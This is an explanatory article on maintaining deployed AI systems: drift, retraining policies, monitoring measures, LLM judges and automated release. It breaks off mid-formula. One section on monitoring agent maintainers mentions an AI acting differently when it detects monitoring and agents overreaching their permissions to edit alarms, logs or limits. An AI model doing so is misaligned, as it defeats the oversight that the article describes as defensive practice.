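# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated maintenance of deployed AI systems: monitoring and accountability

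## What maintenance involves and which decisions can be automated

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with the data, software, instructions and tools around it. Banks use such systems to flag suspicious payments, video platforms use them to choose what to show next, and many companies use large language models to answer customers. Maintenance keeps a system useful after its release. A person or program must monitor the system's performance, find the cause when it gets worse, change the system, test the change and deploy the new version. Engineers once did nearly all of this by hand. Software pipelines now do much of it, and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own) have begun to write the changes too.

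### Why a system gets worse when nobody changes it

Conventional software fails mostly because of something its programmers did. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, points out that models can decay in more ways because the data they receive keep changing. A bank's fraud model, for example, learns from past payments which patterns went with fraud. If criminals then adopt a new method, such as making a run of small purchases through freshly opened accounts, the model lets these through because nothing in its training data marked them as suspicious. The bank's losses rise even though the model has not changed since it was tested.

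This is drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to correct answers that can make a model less accurate. If X is the inputs (amount, time, merchant, age of the account) and Y is the correct answer (fraud or not), the training data come from a joint distribution P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X), where P(Y | X) is the chance of each answer given the inputs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ways this distribution can change. In covariate drift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, customers shop more by phone, but a given kind of payment is as risky as before. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so a payment that used to be safe no longer is. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall rate of fraud. These terms are not used consistently. Sadeghian and colleagues use "drift" alone to mean concept drift, while Google Cloud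 uses "concept drift" for shifts in the inputs.

Drift also varies in pace. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives examples from fraud of sudden drift (new tactics appear overnight after a policy change), slow drift (fraudsters adapt over months) and recurring drift (a spike every Black Friday). Recurring drift complicates maintenance because a model refitted to the holiday season may be wrong again by February.

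A model left unchanged can perform worse as its data drifts. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an anomaly detector on the earliest 60% of a public transaction dataset and ran it unchanged on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The detector flags unusual payments without learning from fraud labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right (1 is perfect), fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the fourth. Between 54% and 70% of the input features had shifted significantly, depending on the period. However, Ozechi did not detect concept drift, because a classifier built to tell old transactions from new ones did no better when it also had the fraud labels.

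So a shift in inputs may be enough to hurt a model, though evidently not every model. A classifier trained on fraud labels from the same early period showed no significant drop, although it was scored on a different measure. Part of the detector's decline may also be due to fraud falling from 4.32% of transactions in the first period to 3.13% in the third, because F1 tends to fall when there are fewer cases to find. Retraining helped only modestly. A detector trained on the third period scored 0.22 on the fourth, compared with 0.20 for the old one.

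Drift is one of several causes. A bank may start to use its fraud model on business accounts, for which nobody designed it, or a payment processor may change the format of a field. Generative models add another difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US standards institute NIST, gives this as one reason to measure systems after release as well as before.

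### The maintenance loop

*When to Retrain* (2026) opens with a fraud model whose error rate climbs five percent in an afternoon. The team can retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or hold to next week's scheduled refresh. Whatever it chooses, it goes through roughly the same cycle:

1. Observe. Software logs the inputs, the outputs and, when they become known, the correct answers. These come late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, so a measured error rate describes the recent past.
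2. Diagnose. The rise may reflect new fraud, faulty data or chance, and each calls for something different.
3. Change. Usually this means retraining, that is, fitting the model again on newer data. It can also mean new code, an extra rule or, for a language model, different instructions. The result is a candidate, a proposed new version that has not yet been released.
4. Test. The candidate runs against the baseline, the current version, on data that neither has learned from. Google Cloud advises a check on separate segments too, because a model can improve on average and get worse for the customers of one region. A team may also set guardrail metrics, measures that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit whatever it improves elsewhere; for a fraud model, the share of honest payments blocked is an obvious one. Any test or approval that a change must pass before it moves on is a gate.
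5. Release. In a canary release a small share of users gets the new version first, so that a fault does limited harm.
6. Watch. If the new version does badly, the team returns to the earlier one, which is a rollback. Otherwise the candidate becomes the baseline and the cycle starts again.

Delay does harm here because the old model keeps scoring payments until its replacement is live, but replacing it too hastily can be worse. Suppose a supplier begins to send amounts in cents instead of dollars. The inputs change and errors rise, much as they do in drift, but the relation the model should learn stays the same. Sadeghian and colleagues describe adapting to corrupted data as an error, not a repair.

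Sadeghian and colleagues propose a policy that retrains only when a detector has flagged drift, enough recent correct answers are available, and the current model's accuracy has measurably fallen. If there are signs of drift but one of these conditions fails, the policy alerts a person and keeps the old model running. If a retrained model does badly in its canary release, or the data feed looks corrupted, it rolls back. They predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but tests on 13 data streams contradicted this. When retraining was cheap, frequent retraining often did better. When retraining was more expensive, the policy beat periodic retraining, retraining at every detection and never retraining, but only on four of the streams and within a limited range of costs. It even lost to plain retraining on the stream with corrupted data, the case that had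 motivated the rollback. The right automatic response therefore depends on the cost of retraining relative to that of a wrong prediction, which somebody in the organisation has to supply.

### Who decides at each step

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the process runs without waiting for approval, while a person supervises and can redirect or stop it. In fully automated maintenance, software makes and releases changes without a person deciding on each one. If the person responsible for approving a change falls asleep, the change waits. If a person supervising on the loop falls asleep, the change goes live without the intended supervision. Full automation has no such dependence, because nobody is assigned to watch the individual change.

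*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the roles by their causal effect on the outcome. A human on the loop can prevent, modify or override an outcome that the process would reach without them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarizes this taxonomy and describes a human in the loop as someone without whom the process produces no outcome. The summary counts both live monitoring and periodic log review as work on the loop, although they give the human very different amounts of control. For example, an engineer who reads the logs on Friday cannot stop a release that went out on Tuesday.

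Writers use "human in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently, partly because the first phrase comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human responses become training data. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) gives "on the loop" another meaning. A developer in the loop corrects the code an agent has written, while a developer on the loop corrects the specifications and checks that led the agent to write it. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can stop a particular change.

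An organisation need not choose one arrangement for the whole cycle. The point is an old one in the study of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can sit at its own level between fully manual and fully automatic. Maintenance divides up in much the same way. For the bank's fraud model, the choices look like this:

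| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | An analyst decides whether a rise in errors needs action | Software opens a case at a set threshold; the analyst can close it | Software opens a case at a set threshold |
| Diagnose | The analyst decides between new fraud, bad data and chance | Software assigns a cause and proceeds; the analyst can overrule it | Software assigns a cause by fixed rules or a model |
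| Change | The team lead approves a retraining before it starts | Retraining starts automatically; an engineer can cancel or redirect it | Retraining starts automatically, on data that software selects |
| Test | An engineer reads the results and signs off | Software passes or rejects the candidate; the engineer can hold it back | Software passes or rejects the candidate on set limits |
| Release | A manager approves the canary release, then the full one | Software widens the release in stages; an engineer can halt it | Software widens the release while guardrail metrics hold |
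| Watch | The engineer on call decides whether to roll back | Software rolls back at a set limit; the engineer can do so earlier | Software rolls back at a set limit |

People still shape the decisions in the right-hand column by choosing the thresholds, the limits and the objective. They make these choices in advance for all cases, which works as long as the cases resemble the ones they had in mind.

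Real plans combine automated steps with human decisions. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a detector for fraudulent business deposits, proposes an automatic alert when the model's 30-day average score drops more than 5% below its baseline or when key inputs shift significantly. The people responsible would then approve the retraining, and software would do the rest, from gathering 12 months of labelled data to testing the result. Nobody had yet put this design into operation.

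Current practice offers some evidence about where approvals should go. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops and found a human approval in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production. Releasing a new fraud model fits at least two of these categories. Almost all the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop as confidence grows. That expectation does not establish how much confidence is enough. One practitioner from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start and then removed step by step. In defence surveillance, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, however good the technology became.

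### From automatic release to agents that write the change

Software companies debated automated release before the question arose for AI models. Eric Ries reported in *Why Continuous Deployment?* (Startup Lessons Learned, 2009) that IMVU, a start-up, had put new code into use about fifty times a day on average, and that critics expected low quality to follow. Jez Humble, on the website Continuous Delivery (2010), distinguished continuous delivery from continuous deployment. In continuous delivery, every version is ready for release at the push of a button and the business decides when to push it, whereas in continuous deployment, every version that passes the automated tests goes to users. The technical work is nearly the same, but only continuous delivery leaves the final decision to a person.

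As their systems grew, companies moved towards removing that person from the release process. By 2016, Facebook's weekly release sometimes contained 10,000 changes, and coordinating it by hand was no longer sustainable, according to the company's *Rapid release at massive scale*. Instagram, the photo-sharing service that Facebook owned, was by then sending code to thousands of servers automatically, as Gorven (2016) described in *Continuous Deployment to Millions of Users 40 Times a Day*.

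Instagram's engineers automated their releases one decision at a time. An engineer used to install a change on a single machine, read its logs and then install it everywhere. First, a script took over these steps but paused for the engineer's approval. Then it began comparing error rates with fixed limits, at first only to issue warnings. Next, the engineers automated choosing which change to release and deciding whether a release had succeeded (it failed if more than 1% of machines could not install it). By then, a person only had to answer "yes" a few times during a normal release, so the engineers automated those approvals too. For a while they switched the automation on only when they were at their desks to supervise, and later they stopped supervising. Anything abnormal still halted the process until a person stepped in. This is the company's own account, but it shows the same release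 process passing through all three arrangements, with each approval dropped only after it had become a formality.

Retraining a model can also be automated. *Continuous Training for Production ML in the TensorFlow Extended (TFX) Platform* (2019) describes Google's pipelines for doing this. A pipeline can start on a schedule, when new data arrive, when accuracy drops or when the inputs shift. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,000 of these pipelines at Google over four months, covering more than 450,000 trained models. The average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and about 1% of pipelines did so more than a hundred times. No team could read through that many candidates. Only one retraining in four led to a release. Some of the other candidates failed a check or were no better than the baseline, and the system held some back only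 to avoid releasing too often.

Many organisations are far from fully automated maintenance. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) use a five-level scale from Microsoft that runs from manual scripts to fully automatic retraining, and they warn that building the full system at the outset is rarely feasible or advisable. Even at the most automated level in Google Cloud's guide, people still analyse the data and the model, and they deploy new versions of the pipeline itself by hand.

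In all these pipelines, human engineers wrote the training recipe and software repeated it on fresh data, whereas AI agents change the recipe itself. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that propose changes to the recommendation model, write the code, train the candidates and select some for trial on live traffic. *AgentX* (2026) presents a comparable system, also in production. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a more cautious split for a search-ranking model, in which agents run the offline work while people keep control of the objective, the final review and the online experiment, and can redirect the agents' search. Engineers designing a gate for retraining could assume that the candidate was the old model trained on newer data, but an agent's candidate may have a new architecture or even a new definition of success.

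A person who approves a change judges that it is good enough and is named as its approver. A careful organisation keeps both the judgement and the name in a change record, a log that links each released change to its data, code, tests, author (human or agent) and approver. If nobody approves a change, it is unclear what evidence can replace a person's judgement and who is accountable for the change, within the organisation and eventually in law.

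## What has to be monitored after deployment

When software releases changes without approval, the team has to rely on measurements for some of the judgement an approver used to provide. The team needs to know whether the system still gives good answers and, if a program maintains it, what that program has been doing. Both can be hard to determine. The correct answers needed to check the system's output often arrive late or not at all, and a dashboard can look healthy while the system gets worse.

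### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST's report AI 800-4 (March 2026) categorizes the kinds of monitoring that deployed AI systems need. For the report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring. The report is based on what practitioners said and wrote, so we can't tell from it how common each problem is. The table adds an example signal for each category, using a bank's customer-service chatbot as the system.

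| Category | Question | Example of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that staff judge acceptable |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response time and share of requests that fail |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of customers who rephrase a question or ask for a person |
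| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's data, and how many succeed |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Share of answers about loans that omit a required warning |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Rate of harmful mistakes in different groups of customers |

These categories get unequal attention. Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, and security less. Both gave less attention to operational and compliance monitoring. Monitoring in practice seems even narrower. Jönsson and colleagues cite a review which found that most monitoring covers technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, with little on fairness, privacy or effects on the business.

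The most general gap is the lack of trusted standards. Participants were often unsure what to measure, which tools to trust and what to do once they had found an anomaly. Many had no reliable set of correct answers to compare outputs with. Logs tend to be scattered across many servers, and more detailed logs reveal more about users. A company that buys its model from a supplier can't see inside it, and the supplier may add features before anyone has worked out how to monitor them. In healthcare, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

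Rao and colleagues also list questions on which practitioners have not agreed, including who should monitor, whether that person or company can also repair the problems they find, and how often to monitor. The frequency should probably depend on how fast harm builds up and how fast evidence arrives, so the bank might count failed requests every minute, read a sample of answers every week and look at loan defaults once a month. The balance between automated and human-validated checks is also unsettled. It depends largely on how far a team can trust the automated checks, the most common of which are drift alarms.

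### Measuring drift

Lenders have monitored drift in credit-scoring models for decades, because they may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. Their usual measure is the population stability index, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define as

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of cases in group j when the lender built the model and Pⱼ is the share now. Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has moved in either direction.

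Suppose that 50% of a lender's applicants were existing customers, 30% were new customers with a credit history and 20% were new customers without one. A year later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The first group contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022 to the population stability index, the second contributes nothing and the third contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041, so the index is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and above 0.25 a substantial one. The lender's monitor therefore raises no alert, even though the share of new customers without a credit history, the group the lender knows least about, has grown by half.

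Whether that shift matters depends on the model's error rate in each group. If the model is wrong about 2% of the first group, 5% of the second and 15% of the third, the shift raises its overall error rate from 5.5% to 6.8%, an increase of nearly a quarter. If it is equally accurate for all three groups, the overall error rate stays the same. The index has the same value in both cases because its formula doesn't include the model's errors.

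The customary levels also don't depend on the number of cases, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. Even if nothing has changed, a small sample will differ from the original data by chance. With k groups, m new cases and a large original dataset, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (k − 1)/m, which is 0.18 for ten groups and 50 cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift and an alarm level of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. Engineers who get false alarms every day may soon stop reading them.

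Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem: in a large enough sample, they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The stability index for the same change is about 0.0001. A lender can control false alarms by simulating many samples of its usual size from the original shares, computing the index for each and setting the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. It still has to decide how large a change is worth acting on.

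A drift detector that rarely raises false alarms may be insensitive. One of the five methods Singh tested gave almost no false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift Singh had deliberately added.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

COVID-19 provided a natural test of whether drift in a model's inputs implies a loss of accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after the disease arrived. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones picked up the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average performance over 14 conditions hardly changed. The average may have hidden larger changes for single conditions, as it did in the study's simulated shifts. Still, a hospital that had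 retrained its model at the first sign of drift would have gained little.

Detection was also slow in that study. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a significant result, and samples of 4,000 did so only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

In a simulation of wireless networks, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, found that an alarm on input drift both gave false alarms and missed real problems. The model they monitored estimates how a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver. The alarm went off in 43% of time windows under one condition that did not harm the model, and in only 13% under another that made its estimates much worse. Over all conditions, it went off in 38% of harmful windows and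 31% of harmless ones, so it was nearly useless for judging whether the model needed attention.

Concept drift is the clearest example of a model losing accuracy without input drift. Suppose interest rates rise and applicants of every kind default more often. The mix of applicants is the same, so the stability index stays near zero, but the model now underestimates every applicant's risk. No measure computed from the inputs alone can detect this.

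Even a team that has the correct answers can choose the wrong measure. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the algorithm's original formula to five years of records. Of the patients in the top tenth of risk, 18.3% went on to be hospitalised or die in the first year and 14.3% in the last, which meant about 18,288 more false positives. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, was 89.87% in both years, and the algorithm found about 48% of the true cases in both. Hospitalisations and deaths had become rarer, but the algorithm still flagged a tenth of all patients. A team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the increase in false positives, which would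 have wasted more of the time of staff following up flagged patients.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a similar case. A model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 became slightly better at ranking patients by their chance of admission (from 0.860 to 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 in the training data to 7.42 over the next six years. Some increase was likely, since a model does best on the data it learned from. The ranking score did not reflect the increase because a model can rank patients correctly and still get their probabilities wrong. A hospital that uses the model to plan beds therefore has to monitor the error in the predicted number of beds.

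Dolin and colleagues warn that any average can also hide a decline in one group of patients. They propose testing in stages, first for whether the data have changed and then for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. If it has, further tests look for the affected groups. The second test needs correct answers from after the release, so the problem of getting them arises again.

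### When correct answers are late or missing

Other outcomes, like confirmed fraud, become known only after a delay. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a subscription service sees that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and that a loan takes months to default. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether an applicant rejected by a lender would have repaid.

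Teams can get round this by estimating current performance from old cases whose outcomes they know. Importance weighting gives more weight to the old cases that resemble today's inputs, then computes the model's score on the weighted set. If a service now has more inactive users, old records of inactive users count for more. This assumes that inactive users behave as they did before, which fails if some users only appear inactive. Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service whose data pipeline fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros. These users look inactive but are no more likely to cancel than before.

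In one test, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 when behaviour had really changed. When the pipeline had failed, its estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. A method that assumed only the recording had changed was off by 0.05 for the broken pipeline and by 0.41 for the change in behaviour. Teams should therefore monitor the pipeline itself (missing values, stale tables, failed matches) before they trust an estimate of this kind. Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change together on the old cases, which generally gave better estimates in experiments with simulated faults.

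Waiting for errors to show up is more reliable than running statistical tests, but slower. In the supply-chain forecasts of *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector based on forecasting errors took 12 days to distinguish drift from normal variation, while statistical tests took 6 days but raised more false alarms. Choosing an alarm level involves the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor that checks for gaps in a clinical risk model's performance between groups of patients. At one setting, it caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts after about 3,000 patients on average and raised 27 false alarms. In a second set of patients, the strictest setting raised no false alarms, but its average delay was 5.25 monitoring periods, compared with 1.25 at the loosest setting. Statistical methods can't determine how many patients a faulty model may score before somebody looks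 at it, so the hospital has to decide.

Many teams fall back on a proxy, which they can measure immediately and hope will track quality. But a proxy can rise while quality falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 30 long dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in turns 81 to 100, while a stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Stability can be high even when a model keeps making the same mistake.

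A better kind of proxy uses correct answers that the team already has. A bank, for example, could regularly ask its chatbot questions with known answers. Radio receivers get known reference signals along with the data, and Darabi and colleagues hid some of these from the model and checked how well it reconstructed them. This monitor raised an alarm in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones. But when software used the monitor to choose between the new model and a conventional method, the receiver failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, compared with 16–17% with the conventional method alone, even though the average error of the estimates fell. The new model's errors were smaller on average but lay in the direction that disrupted decoding most.

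### How many outputs people have to check

Often no later event reveals whether a chatbot's answer was right, so somebody has to read a sample of its outputs. The sample should be random. Customer ratings are a poor substitute because, as a participant in the NIST workshops noted, the people who answer pop-up surveys tend to be the unhappy ones.

The sample also has to be larger than many people expect. Suppose that 95% of the chatbot's answers have been acceptable and the bank wants to notice a fall to 93%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the minimum number of cases as

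N = [(z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

Here p₀ is 0.95, p₁ is 0.93 and δ is the difference, 0.02. The bank accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, so z₁ is 1.96. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, so z₂ is 0.84. The top of the fraction is 1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.255 ≈ 0.642. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 1,030 answers. The handbook recommends a correction that adds another 50.

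At five minutes an answer, 1,030 checks take about 86 hours. That number assumes the bank knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample too, it needs roughly 2,200 answers from each period. To assess mortgage customers separately, it would have to check another 1,030 answers from that group. Large failures take far fewer checks to find. By the same formula, 53 answers are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 85%. Human checks on this scale can therefore catch a serious fault quickly, but a slow decline only over weeks. If the bank releases a new version every day, it will replace most versions long before it can tell whether they were two points worse.

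### Language models as judges

The main reason to have a second language model do the grading is that human checks are expensive. The model gets the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and returns a score. The natural standard for its grading is how well people agree with one another on the same task, which is often not very well.

By that standard, the best recent judges do well on some tasks. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six criteria. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with the scores of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. For a weaker judge, the correlation with the experts was 0.43. Soundness was the hardest criterion for both people and models, and the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found, on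 only ten pairs of research reports, that a model judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time.

Clear rules make agreement easier. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models comply with the norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 1,000 responses using a fixed rubric, and each pair agreed on 90.5–93.2% of them. Two model judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of a larger set. Agreement was lowest on the benchmark's "covert" prompts, both among people and between people and models.

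Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people grade legal reasoning about human-rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16–0.33). The human average was itself an unreliable standard, because the three people hardly agreed at all on how comprehensive an answer was. The low correlation therefore shows that adding more model judges would not have settled whether the models' grades were right, though it does not show that those grades were wrong.

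The most worrying result for maintenance comes from *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law. On average, the model judge's grades were almost identical to those of human reviewers. But on whether a solution's result was correct, the correlation between judge and humans was 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for solutions written by language models, which are the only kind a deployed chatbot produces. One judge passed a test for replacing a human grader on the human-written solutions but failed it on the model-written ones, though there were very few human graders to compare it with.

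A judge's mistakes make a decline in quality look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge passes a share s of the acceptable answers and a share f of the unacceptable ones, and p is the true share of acceptable answers. The judge's pass rate is then sp + f(1 − p), and a true fall of δ appears as a fall of only (s − f)δ. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.40, the chatbot's decline from 95% to 93% appears as a drop from 92.25% to 91.15%. Detecting that drop takes about 4,800 graded answers instead of 1,030, but a model can easily grade that many.

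A bigger problem arises if s or f changes. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives wrong answers that sound more convincing, so the judge now passes 60% of them. If the true rate has fallen to 93%, the pass rate is 92.55%, which is higher than before, and monitoring by the judge alone would record an improvement. People therefore need to grade some of the same answers as the judge, including ones it has passed, and do so again whenever the chatbot or the judge changes. This still takes fewer human checks than grading every answer by hand.

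### Monitoring the maintainer

All of this applies whoever makes the changes. If a pipeline or an agent makes them, the team has to monitor the maintainer too, because a change can do damage that the system's own measurements will not show for weeks. For the bank's fraud model, the team should track at least the following:

- Number and size of changes. Size might mean lines of code, or the share of payments on which the old and new versions disagree. Small losses add up. If a guardrail metric lets each release block 0.1 percentage points more honest payments, ten releases can block a full point more without failing a gate. A regular comparison with a fixed version from, say, six months earlier would reveal this.
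- Acceptance rate, the share of candidates that pass every gate. In the Google pipelines described earlier, about one retraining in four led to a release. Other systems will have other rates, but a sudden jump from a quarter to nine-tenths is a reason to check whether a test has stopped working.
- Rollback rate. A rise suggests that the gates let bad versions through. A rate of zero is ambiguous, since it may mean that every release was good or that nobody noticed the bad ones.
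- Permissions used. An agent that retrains the fraud model has to read payment data and start training jobs. It has no obvious need to edit the alarm levels or open customers' correspondence, so the team should look at any attempt to do so, including attempts that fail.
- Spending on computing, calls to language models and staff time. If the cost per released change doubles, the agent may be stuck or may be trying many more candidates than before.
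- Complete change records. Software can compare the versions that are running with the versions on record. A running version without a record, or a record without its data, tests or approver, should raise an alarm.
- Alarms that reach a person able to act. The team can test this by sending a practice alarm and timing how long it takes until somebody with the authority to stop a release responds.

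Most of these signals have no established limits, so each team has to learn what is normal from its own history. Collecting the signals can also be difficult. Rao and colleagues report that identifiers for agents are not yet standard, which makes it hard to trace an unexpected action to the agent that took it. When several agents work on different machines, communication delays can make it impossible to record the state of all of them at one moment. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that an AI system might behave differently when it detects monitoring. At a minimum, the maintainer should not be able to change its own logs, alarm levels or spending limits.

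Every alarm should have a planned response as well as a recipient. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which advises laboratories that use AI to examine tissue samples, recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the system. Crossing a threshold may lead to an investigation, a referral to someone more senior, a supervised update or, if patients are at risk, a temporary suspension. The paper recommends considering retraining only after someone has found the cause, and advises against retraining automatically after every shift.

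## How automated retraining, release and rollback work

Many companies retrain models routinely, whether or not an alarm has gone off. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a platform that runs over 20,000 training jobs a month and retrains many of its models daily or weekly. At that rate, software has to make most of the decisions between the start of a training run and the model's release. One run for the bank's fraud model might go as follows.

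### Trigger and data checks

Each of the usual triggers for a retraining run has a weakness. A schedule starts runs whether or not anything has changed, drift alarms are often false, and a fall in performance shows only once enough correct answers have arrived. Under the policy Sadeghian and colleagues propose, retraining waits until 70% of the cases chosen for training have correct answers. With 2,700 such cases and answers that arrive 800 cases late, retraining cannot start until about 2,690 cases after the drift began. An analyst can start a run sooner by hand, or cancel one that a false alarm set off.

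The newest payments and their labels then go through data checks. In Google Cloud's scheme, data in an unexpected format stop the run so that people can investigate, while a significant change in the data's statistics is a reason to retrain. Retraining on changed values is risky because the mistaken amounts in cents described earlier would arrive in the usual field as ordinary numbers. Unless someone has set a range of plausible values for that field, the pipeline will train on the wrong amounts.

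Stricter checks can also flag good data or miss corrupt data. Sadeghian and colleagues flag data as corrupt if, for example, an input's average moves more than three standard deviations from its past value or the input freezes at one value. A single limit on how long a value could stay constant wrongly flagged inputs that are normally idle for long periods, so they gave each input its own limit. Randomly resampled values could get through because resampling barely changes the average. They therefore added a check on the size of the jumps between successive values.

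Labels can be wrong too. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends labelling clear cases automatically and sending ambiguous ones to people. For the bank, an ambiguous case might be a customer disputing a payment that a family member made.

### Training and comparison with the baseline

The system trains a candidate model on the checked data, using the existing recipe. The training job can crash, or the candidate can be too slow to score payments in time. Uber sets limits on response time and produces a standard report for every training run, covering data quality, the most influential inputs and the test results. Anyone who has to approve the release can start from that report.

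Software then compares the candidate with the baseline, both overall and by group. Suppose 90% of fraud is on domestic payments and 10% on foreign ones, and the baseline catches 70% of each. A candidate that catches 74% of domestic fraud and 50% of foreign fraud beats the baseline overall, at 71.6%, but would let through far more foreign fraud. A guardrail metric for each group would block it if the test data contain enough foreign fraud to measure the rate.

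A person has to decide, in advance or case by case, how much loss for one group the bank should accept in exchange for a gain for another. The candidate model may also look better than it is if the team has tested many others on the same data.

### Shadow test, canary and full release

Next, the candidate goes through a shadow test, in which it receives the same live payments as the baseline. Software logs the candidate's answers, but only the baseline's answers take effect. By 2025, Uber had shadow tests in over 75% of its critical online uses. A shadow test shows whether the candidate copes with live data and how often it disagrees with the baseline. An analyst can read a sample of the disagreements, which is far less work than looking for errors among all payments. But the test can't show how customers would react to the candidate's decisions, because they never experience them.

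If fraud has really changed, a good candidate should disagree with a stale baseline, so frequent disagreement alone is not a reason to reject it. When correct answers arrive late, Sadeghian and colleagues abandon a candidate early only if it disagrees often and also gives the same answer to every case while the baseline's answers vary.

The candidate's decisions first take effect in the canary release. In the version that Sadeghian and colleagues tested, the candidate handles 20% of cases and then, if it does well enough, all of them, while the old model keeps scoring in the background. Software rolls back the release if the candidate's accuracy is below the baseline's by more than a set margin, if the candidate does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the correct answers don't arrive in time.

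To become the new baseline, the candidate must win enough of the cases that exactly one of the models gets right. If it alone is right in *a* cases and the baseline alone in *b* cases, the score is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

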